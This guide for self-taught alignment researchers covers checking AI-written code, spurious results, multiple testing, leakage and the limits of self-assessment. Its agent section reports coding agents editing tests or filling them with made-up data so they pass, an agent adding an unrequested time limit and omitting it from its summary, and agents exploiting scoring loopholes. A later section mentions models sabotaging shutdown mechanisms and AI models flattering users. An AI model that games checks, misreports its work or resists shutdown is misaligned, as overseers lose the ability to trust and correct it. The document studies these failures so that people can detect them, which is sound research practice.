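Some of his debugging depended on comparing results and thoughts from days or weeks apart. He also needed to know which version of the code had produced each result, which is easy to lose track of if you edit the program during a run. The service he rented computers from saved the code automatically with every run. He also recommends recording as many measurements as possible, although he admits this may be hindsight, because he now knows which ones he needed.

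### Code that an AI agent wrote

These checks matter more when a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, has done the programming. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 researchers' accounts of a task they had used an AI tool for. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see if it worked, which finds few silent bugs. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an earlier or known result, 2.8% mentioned a set of tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation wasn't reliably associated with which checks they reported. They may have done checks they didn't mention. Still, nearly all of them worked at universities or other institutions and presumably had colleagues, yet few mentioned asking anyone, so a solo learner may be less disadvantaged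 here than she thinks.

*Writing scientific code using agents* explains that agents tend to write code that hides errors. A web server should keep running whatever happens, so programmers usually consider it good practice to handle errors quietly, and agents do the same in research code. If a file of activations is missing, the agent's program might use a different file and still report an accuracy. The post recommends giving agents a standing instruction that the program must stop with an error whenever something isn't as expected. It also recommends having the program check expected properties of the data, such as the number of items in the output.

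The second measure is more reliable, because agents don't always follow instructions. In Marginally Interesting's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well* (2026), a data scientist describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of 20 runs hit the limit, and the agent's summary didn't mention it. His instructions, marked "CRITICAL", also told the agent to explain what it was doing in scripts he couldn't see, but it failed to do so about 80% of the time. A line of code that stops the program unless 20 results come back works even when the agent misses an instruction.

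The learner should decide on the tests herself. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, advise writing the tests before asking for the code. They warn that AI agents often change tests to make them pass, or fill them with made-up data, so she should keep the expected answers where the agent can't edit them. The agent's own tests are a poor substitute for hers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose programs passed their own checks and then failed an independent evaluation, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents' tests barely reduced the chance of missing a mistake.

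*Built on Broken Assumptions* also gives a reason to check each piece of code before asking for the next. When the existing code had been verified, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it. A single unverified mistake raised the failure rate on the next request by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling it.

Asking the agent to do the task again is also a weak test. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had models try to fix each bug five times. Of GPT-5's failing runs, 68% were on bugs where all five attempts produced a plausible fix that didn't work. Newer models may fail less often, but a model that misunderstands a request once may well misunderstand it the same way again.

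If the agent also interprets the results, she can test it on data with no signal. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It answered 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled. They also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the columns. For five datasets, the agent leaned toward yes and its answers clearly differed from those on shuffled data. For another five, its average answer was no. For the last one it averaged 55.8, a weak yes, but its answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to be trusted. A single run could still have produced a yes for a dataset that didn't support one. A learner can't always do 200 runs, but even a few on shuffled data would show her whether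 the agent finds effects that aren't there.

BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends an easier check, in which the learner has the same model summarize its code, then asks it questions until she is confident that the code is right. Comparing the summary with what she asked for can reveal a misunderstanding, but given what O'Brien and colleagues found, her confidence isn't a good sign that she has checked enough. She should also read the agent's working notes. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four incidents in which agents exploited loopholes in how their work was scored, and in two of them the agents had described the loophole in their own reports.

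### Assumptions she doesn't know she made

A person can't test an assumption she doesn't know she made. Suppose again that the false statements in the learner's dataset are longer than the true ones, and that the dataset comes from the paper she is replicating. The loss starts at 0.69, and shuffling the labels lowers the accuracy to 50%. The decoded statements and labels are correct, she reproduces the published number, and her activations match those from a trusted implementation. When she replaces the activations with random numbers, the accuracy falls as it should. There is no bug in her code, but the probe may still be detecting length.

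Writing a second, slower version of the code doesn't help if the researcher has misunderstood the paper, because both versions will contain the same mistake and agree. Reading the data and the answers is more useful here, because she can notice something odd without having thought of it in advance. But she probably won't notice by eye that one group of statements is two words longer on average, and she has no reason to calculate it unless she has already thought of length.

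## If the code is correct, why can the result still be false?

The learner whose probe detects length has correct code, and the accuracy she measured is real, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model represents truth. Her result is spurious, meaning it comes from chance, an unfair comparison or flawed data, and would not survive a proper test.

### Twenty tests and one result

Researchers judge whether a result could be luck by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were nothing to find. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so someone who tests a false idea still gets a significant result one time in twenty. If she tests 20 false ideas, the chance that none looks significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so she has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

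A researcher who tries one idea at five layers, on two datasets, with two ways of averaging over tokens, may not notice that she has run 20 tests. If she reports only the best result, her readers won't know about the other 19.

How far she can trust a positive result also depends on how often her ideas are right. Suppose that 10% of a beginner's hypotheses are true, and that her experiments have a power of 80%, meaning that they detect a real effect 80% of the time. For every 1,000 hypotheses:

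| | Positive results from the 100 true hypotheses | Positive results from the 900 false ones | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| She runs one test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| She tries five analyses and counts any success | 80 | 204 | 28% |

The 204 comes from the chance that at least one of five tests of a false hypothesis succeeds, which is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. (It is a coincidence that 64% appears in both calculations.)

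The 10% share of true hypotheses is only an assumption. If half of her hypotheses are true, 94% of her positive results are true with one test and 78% with five. Five analyses of the same data tend to give similar results, so they produce fewer false positives than five independent tests. But a small experiment may have much less power. With 30% power and 10% of her hypotheses true, only 40% of her positive results are true, even if she runs a single test.

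In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, so with 20 tests each p-value has to be below 0.25%. This needs no extra computing, but it makes real effects harder to detect, and the researcher also has to count the analyses she abandoned.

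Some of these choices don't feel like separate analyses. Alignment researchers often have a language model judge whether another model's answers are harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and varied whether an answer exactly at the cutoff counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes for deception and found that the choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. If someone tries several prompts and reports the best result, that result mostly reflects her choice of prompt.

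### The same experiment with a different seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks explaining differences that were probably due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), they describe fine-tuning existing language models (training them further) to reason in Greek, which hardly changed accuracy. They blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting.

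A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, because another 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. But this margin doesn't include the variation between training runs, which was about twice as large here. To find out how many runs they needed for each configuration, they used a standard formula:

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *σ* / *Δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, and *Δ* is the difference they want to detect. The two constants set the significance level at 5% and the power at 90%. They needed about 11 runs per configuration to confirm their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either, although they had eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. (Three runs give only a rough estimate of *σ*, so these numbers are rough too.)

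Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so someone with little compute should look for large effects. The same project found one in the language its models reasoned in. Before fine-tuning, they reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases. Afterwards, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and that rate hardly varied with the seed.

Safety measurements also depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so a learner could have found the direction of the effect with a single run, but she couldn't have used single runs to decide which of two datasets was worse. In *Planted in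 Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measures cognitive biases in language models, some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but the averages over three seeds showed a stable pattern.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a researcher who tries several can easily find one with a large gap. But someone who compares two methods with five seeds each gets only one split, and can't tell whether it is misleading. Henderson and colleagues also noted that published papers often averaged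 fewer than five runs, or selected the best few.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to avoid some false results. They show one agent that learns to cross a maze almost perfectly, then run 30 agents with the same algorithm to see whether the first result was luck. The best and worst agents differ widely. To compare algorithms, they recommend two stages. The researcher first tries different settings, with several runs of each, and chooses the best. Then she runs the chosen settings again with new seeds and reports only these new runs, because the chosen settings probably did best in the first stage partly by luck.

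They also distinguish a demonstration from a scientific study. One successful run is enough to show that an agent can cross the maze, but not that the algorithm is reliable or better than another. A learner who can do only one run can still publish it as an honest demonstration.

### Weak baselines

A new method can also look good because the method it is compared with performs poorly. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm on the same task with the same network size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher whose own method averages 1,000 could report that it scores almost five times as high as the standard algorithm or about half as high, depending on which implementation she used. Settings matter as much. Another algorithm, on a different task, scored 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one.

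A bad baseline is usually an accident. A researcher spends two weeks adjusting her own method and runs the baseline once with its default settings. To make the comparison fair, she has to give both the same effort, so if she tries 20 settings for her method, she should try 20 for the baseline.

The baseline also has to isolate what the learner is studying. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd data, one set about unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of toilet humor. Judged in the usual way, 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. If the learner's dataset produces 6%, most of that may come from fine-tuning on anything unusual, and the obvious comparison, with the model before fine-tuning,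 wouldn't show this.

A classifier that uses several simple properties of the text, such as its length and words, is a better baseline for the probe than a search for the word "not". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight published probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which determines how well they separate the intended concept from concepts that happen to occur with it. Gupta and colleagues warn that deception probes may react to villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary.

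### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain what they are looking for, which is an unusually good control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this with BERT, an older language model. A probe on an untrained copy, whose weights are random, still predicts better than chance whether a film review is positive.

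A probe can succeed on an untrained network because random weights scramble the input without erasing the information in it. The activations for a review that contains "terrible" differ from those for a review that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn that difference even though the network doesn't understand either word.

The paper turns this into a test. It compares the probe on the trained model with probes on *B* untrained copies, and calculates:

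*p* = (1 + the number of untrained copies that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

In a test with 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of a trained BERT model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained copies. In a third experiment, probes on a different model predicted the location of places from their names. Much of the information was already in the embeddings, the numbers the model assigns to each token before its first layer. Training had still added something, because the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than random ones.

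A learner could use this control to expose the length problem that her code checks missed. An untrained network also processes longer statements differently from shorter ones, so a probe trained on it would probably do well too. She would then know that her 90% needed another explanation, even if she had never thought of length. A good score on the untrained network wouldn't prove that the trained model lacks a representation of truth, but she couldn't use probe accuracy alone as evidence for one.

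Repeating an analysis on a randomized model, as a control, has had its largest effect on work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize. To check whether the features are understandable, researchers have a language model describe when each one is active, then test how well the description predicts its activity on new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In many cases, the features from the trained and randomized models received similar scores.

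Features from random models mostly responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe and predict, while features from later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and other researchers found a clear advantage for trained models that play chess. So sparse autoencoders may well have found things that a model has learned, but a high average score isn't evidence that they did.

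*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and instead randomized parts of the autoencoder. Those parts stayed at their random starting values or, in one version, could move only slightly. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's knowledge. The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. One popular type reproduced about two thirds of the variation in these activations but recovered only three of the features. Another type recovered nearly all of the features, but fewer than half when some were much rarer than others, as they are in practice.

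### Choosing among thousands of features

Even if the features are meaningful, a learner who searches them for one related to her topic has the 20-test problem on a much larger scale. Testing all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder at the 5% level would give about 1,600 false positives.

Enkhbayar (2025) uses a method called knockoffs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* For each feature, he creates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but is constructed without looking at the labels. He trains one classifier on the real and fake features together and compares the weights of the two features in each pair. If a real feature is unrelated to the label, its fake should be equally likely to receive the larger weight. The number of fakes that beat their real features by a large margin therefore estimates how many real features won by that margin through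 luck.

He tested this on film reviews with a small model, using the 512 most active features. With a target of 10% false discoveries, he selected 129 features. Meeting that target means that at most 11 fakes won by as large a margin.

He concludes that the other 75% are noise, which doesn't follow. If two features contain the same information, the classifier may give nearly all the weight to one of them. The 10% is also an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false. The guarantee depends on how well the fakes imitate the real features. He drew the fakes from a bell-shaped distribution, although most sparse features are zero most of the time. He used one model, one layer and one seed. Still, the method runs on an ordinary computer and deals with a problem that many researchers ignore.

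### When the test contains the answers

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because they include only errors that someone looked for and found.

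They describe eight types. Some are simple, such as testing a model on its own training examples. Others are easy to miss:

- **Near-duplicates.** "Lyon is in France" is in the training data and "The city of Lyon is in France" is in the test data. The learner should put all statements about Lyon on the same side.
- **Preparing the data before splitting it.** If she uses the whole dataset to choose which activations to give the probe, she has already used the test labels.
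- **A feature that gives away the answer.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reexamined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. Peer review has missed leakage in other fields too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered the leakage.

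A learner can create leakage gradually by looking at the test score too often. Suppose she has a useless probe for each of 12 layers and tests them all on the same 100 statements. Each should score 50%, give or take 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 58% on average. If she then also chooses the best learning rate on those statements, the score will rise further. She can prevent this by splitting the data into three parts: one for training, one for making all her choices, and one for a single test at the end.

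### Vivid examples

If a model threatens its user in 1% of conversations, a researcher who reads 200 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one threat. That transcript shows that the model can behave this way, but it may be striking, and readers will remember it better than the many conversations without a threat.

A surprising result may also have an ordinary explanation. Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that much of this behavior came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A researcher can test such an explanation by rewriting the instructions and rerunning the experiment.

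She should also report how often the behavior occurred and choose her examples at random. Heap and colleagues showed a random sample of their features, so readers could see the boring ones too.

### What the remedies cost

A person with little computing can afford most of these remedies if she studies finished models. They become expensive when she has to train models herself. Roughly:

| Remedy | Cost when probing a finished model | Cost when fine-tuning models |
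|---|---|---|
| Control without the relevant learning | 20 untrained copies, each run once on the data | A second fine-tune, on harmless data |
| Baseline given equal effort | Minutes of computing and perhaps a day of her time | As many runs as her own method had |
| Several seeds | Minutes | The whole bill again for each seed |
| Held-out data opened once | Fewer examples for everything else | The same |
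| Written plan | Half an hour | Half an hour |

Twenty untrained copies are just enough for significance in a single test, because if the trained model beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires 239 copies, so choosing one layer in advance takes less compute.

Controls for sparse autoencoders take more computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, a powerful processor, to train each autoencoder. Training one normal autoencoder and one crippled one, with three seeds each, would take about 72 hours. She might need less time, since Heap and colleagues used only a fifth as much text in their main experiments and got similar results when they repeated some of them with far more.

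Holding back data makes the final result less precise. If she holds back 200 statements and the probe gets 90% of them right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. She also has to avoid looking at those statements early, and nobody else will know if she looks.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Writing down a prediction before a run helps a learner notice bugs. To guard against false positives, she also has to write down how she will analyze the result, because each choice she makes after seeing the data is a chance to get the answer she wants. For the probe, her plan might name the layer and token position, the baseline, the number of seeds, and any statements she will exclude. It should also say what result would count against her hypothesis, such as the probe beating the text-only classifier by less than five points.

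Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote such a plan before the last stage of their project, in which they used reinforcement learning to try to fix three defects in a model. They trained another model with random rewards as a control. Two of the defects almost disappeared. The model also improved by 9.1 points at following an instruction to think in English, but they reported that this fell short of the target they had set. Without the plan, they could easily have presented this improvement as a third success.

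She could follow her plan perfectly and still publish the probe that detects length. A plan also makes little sense while she is exploring and has no hypothesis yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands. She can look at anything she likes then, as long as she later tests her findings on new data and tells readers which results came from exploring.

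### Publishing what didn't work

Suppose 20 people working alone each run one careful test of the same false idea. On average, one of them gets a positive result by chance. If only that person writes it up, readers see one successful experiment and no failures, even though nobody did anything wrong. Writing up a negative result takes no extra computing, but it takes a few days and mostly benefits other people.

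The learner also has to say how large an effect she could have missed. With three seeds per method and the variation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, she could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. If she found no difference, the new method might still be 5 points better. She can write, "I found no improvement, and I would probably have missed one smaller than 12 points." This is useful to the next person, who might otherwise conclude that the method doesn't work.

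## How well can people judge their own skill and results?

Even with the checks described so far, the learner has to judge whether she has tested her code enough, whether her baseline is fair, and whether she is ready for something harder. On a team she could ask somebody. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people judge their own skill and work, mostly with students and employees. None of the studies below tested people learning alignment research alone, so the numbers may not apply to them, although some of the reasons behind the numbers probably do.

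### Students who did badly and didn't know it

Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who lack a skill often can't tell, because they would need the same skill to recognize their mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule won't notice when she breaks it.

Researchers gave tests to Cornell undergraduates and asked each student where her score ranked among the others. A student at the 12th percentile scored higher than 12% of the group.

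| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: real percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: real percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The weakest students rated themselves far too high, but still lower than the strongest students rated themselves. This differs from popular accounts, in which beginners are often the most confident.

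In the card problems, a student sees four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. She has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. The 7 is tempting, but nothing behind it could break the rule. (A researcher who only runs experiments that could confirm her idea is turning over the 7.)

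On average, students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten problems and thought they had solved 5.5. After the test, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of training in solving such problems. The weakest students who got the training lowered their estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while those who didn't get it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The training taught the method for exactly these problems, so it's not very surprising that people could then mark their own tests. But a learner can use the same effect by rereading her old projects after learning a new technique, and may find mistakes she couldn't see before.

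A follow-up to the grammar test suggests that reading good papers can teach her only so much about what good work looks like. The 17 weakest and 19 strongest students each graded five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores (0 means unrelated, 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly) averaged 0.37 for the weakest students and 0.66 for the strongest. The weakest students also did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better tests than their own.

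Kruger and Dunning didn't think that a lack of skill always keeps people from seeing their mistakes. A golfer who hits the ball onto the hood of a parked car can see that she missed, however little she knows about golf. Similarly, a learner can tell that something is wrong when her program crashes. But she may not notice a silent bug in her probe, just as a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar may not notice when he breaks it.

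### How much of the pattern is statistics?

Since 2002, other researchers have argued that regression to the mean can explain most of this pattern without a psychological cause. A student with a very low score is usually both weak and unlucky. Her opinion of herself doesn't fully reflect the bad luck, so it will be closer to average than her score. Kruger and Dunning had already argued that regression alone should produce equally large errors at both ends of the score range, whereas the errors they found were much larger at the bottom.

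But most people also rate themselves above average. Suppose every student guesses that she is at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter is at about the 12th percentile on average, so these students overrate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter is at about the 88th, so they underrate themselves by about 23. These gaps look a lot like the ones in the table, even though the weak students in this example know no less about themselves than the strong ones do.

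Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, recount this argument and add another. They had 665 students in Moscow predict their grade in a statistics exam, with a bonus point for anyone who came within three points. Because grades were out of 100, a student who would score 5 had little room to guess too low, and one who would score 95 little room to guess too high. A model with only the true grade, random error and these limits produced the Dunning–Kruger curve, so they concluded that the effect is a statistical artifact.

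That conclusion is too strong. To match the students' curve closely, the model needed random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the standard deviation of the students' actual errors was about 13. Even a perfect fit would show only that the data could arise without a psychological cause, not that they did.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answers the critics by citing studies designed to avoid the problem. Feld and colleagues grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck in the exam couldn't put anyone in the bottom group. The effect became smaller but didn't disappear. Jansen and colleagues ran two studies, on logic and on grammar, with more than 3,500 people in each. In the model that best explained people's errors, weak performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

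Dunning also describes a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients. Of the 36 who failed the test, only three realized it. After watching themselves on video, 17 did.

One result on the critics' side is disputed. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported that people misjudge their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence. According to *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), this finding probably comes from how they recoded people's answers.

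Statistical effects and a general tendency to overrate oneself probably produce much of the pattern, and weak performers' trouble in seeing their own mistakes probably adds to it. The remedy depends on the cause. If a learner misjudges herself because one test is a noisy measure, taking several will help. If she can't see her mistakes, thinking harder about how good she is won't help until she learns more or someone points them out. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes that confidence can diverge from performance, especially where independent feedback is weak.

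Weak students may have some sense that their estimates of their own results are unreliable. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) mentions a study by Miller and Geraci in which weak students overestimated their results more than strong students did, but were also less sure of their estimates.

### When self-ratings are more accurate

Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

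If self-ratings and abilities both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that of 100 people whose self-ratings are in the top half of their group, about 59 are also in the top half for ability, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The correlation was lowest, at 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling whether somebody is lying, where people rarely find out if they were right. It was highest, at 0.63, for ability in a language. Speakers get feedback all the time, because other people either understand them or don't. (The 0.63 may be a bit high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies, found 0.47.)

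Zell and Krizan also compared different kinds of tasks and questions:

| More accurate | Correlation | Less accurate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific ability | 0.28 | Rating ability in general | 0.18 |
| Objective test | 0.30 | Another person's judgment | 0.22 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Complex task | 0.20 |

These differences are small. Those in the last two rows come from only two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether any of the differences could be due to chance. They were surprised that people rated themselves hardly any more accurately after taking a test (0.29) than before it (0.27), so people evidently don't learn much about how well they did a task from doing it.

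Alignment research is complex, unfamiliar to a beginner, and often has no objective test. A learner can still replace a vague question that is nearly impossible to answer, such as "Am I good at interpretability?", with a specific one she can answer the same day, such as "Can I record a model's activations and match a reference implementation by this evening?" In a 2014 Iowa State University news release, Krizan similarly recommended specific measures because they leave people less freedom to interpret an ability in their own favor.

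People rely most on comparing themselves with others when they estimate their own intelligence, according to *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012). Someone who works alone has few people to compare herself with and will find that comparison hard to replace. She may get plenty of praise from an AI model, but these models tend to flatter.

A correlation doesn't reveal which way people err. If everybody overrated herself by exactly 20 points, the correlation would be a perfect 1.

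### When she wants the result to be true

A learner who has spent three weeks on a method wants it to work. Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist, argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people need reasons that would convince a neutral observer before they can believe what they want to believe. But they search for those reasons in a biased way, which makes reasons for the conclusions they want easier to find. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the warning didn't cover, consumption made no such difference.

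Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva for an enzyme with a strip of ordinary yellow paper that never changed color. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had a deficiency. Those who thought the result was bad news waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to repeat the test.

In a third experiment, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) used the same kind of card problem as Kruger and Dunning. People solved it much more often when they wanted the rule to be false, for example because it linked their personality type to an early death. So people may know how to look for evidence against a claim but not do it for claims they like.

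In research, this affects which bugs get fixed. Suppose a quarter of a learner's experiments have a bug that adds 8 points to the accuracy she measures, another quarter have one that subtracts 8, and the rest are correct, so her results are right on average. Suppose she looks for bugs only when a result disappoints her, and always finds them. Every correction she makes is right, but afterwards her results are 2 points too high on average, because all the remaining bugs raise her accuracy.

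She can avoid this by running the same checks on every result, including the ones she likes. It's hard because when a result looks good, further checking can only spoil it.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also misjudge something as simple as whether a tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

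The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times. One likely reason is that a programmer finds out how long each task took but, even after years of work, never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

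The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the real speedup is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much larger.

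The first trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, even after many hours of using it, though it doesn't prove that AI slows programmers down today. A learner could likewise be wrong that a new note-taking system, or a new way of choosing experiments, has made her faster. She could flip a coin before each task to decide whether to use the new method, and record the times, but she would learn very little from 20 tasks, since Becker and colleagues still had an interval from 2% to 39% after 246.

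### Conviction comes before doubt

Experienced researchers with good taste often show strong conviction about a research direction. Neel Nanda warns beginners that they tend to develop such conviction well before they learn not to feel it about bad ideas.

Dunning describes an experiment that may help to explain this. Participants answered questions such as how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually (£265). Some people assume that money grows by the same amount each year, so they answer £200 and are quite confident. People without a theory are more aware that they don't know. Overconfidence was greatest among people who consistently applied a wrong theory.

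A beginner in alignment research soon picks up theories of this kind. If she believes that an accurate probe shows what a model "knows", she can quickly and confidently interpret the score from every experiment, where before she would have had to ask someone what it meant. Each good score will then seem to confirm the theory.

Nanda thinks it is good experience, once or twice, to pursue an idea that seems certain to be great and find out that it was wrong, especially in the small practice projects he recommends to beginners. In those projects the mistake wastes a few days, rather than the months it could waste in a longer one.

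### People who underrate themselves

Some people make the opposite mistake and underestimate themselves. In 1978, Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described successful women who were convinced, despite their records, that they had fooled everyone about their ability. They called this the impostor phenomenon. Dena Bravata and colleagues (2020) reviewed 62 studies of it and found that estimates of how many people have such feelings ranged from 9% to 82%. The estimates depended largely on the questionnaire and the cutoff, so they are a poor guide to how common the feelings are.

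In the grammar test, the top quarter of students knew roughly how many questions they had answered correctly (they guessed 16.9 and averaged 16.4). They still underrated their rank by 19 points, because they assumed the other students had done just as well. After grading five other tests, they raised their estimates.

A solo learner is unlikely to get that correction. She mostly sees published papers, which are usually the work of several experienced people and leave out the months when nothing worked. If she is stuck on a replication for two months, she might conclude that she has no talent, unless she knows that Matthew Rahtz's replication took eight months.

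Underrating has a cost too. Zell and Krizan point out that people who think too little of their abilities may not pursue careers in which they could have succeeded. On the other hand, feeling like an impostor isn't evidence of hidden ability, and some people who feel out of their depth are. The feeling and its absence are both poor measures of skill. (Admission decisions by mentored programs look more objective, but they measure more than skill.)

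### Which hunches can she trust?

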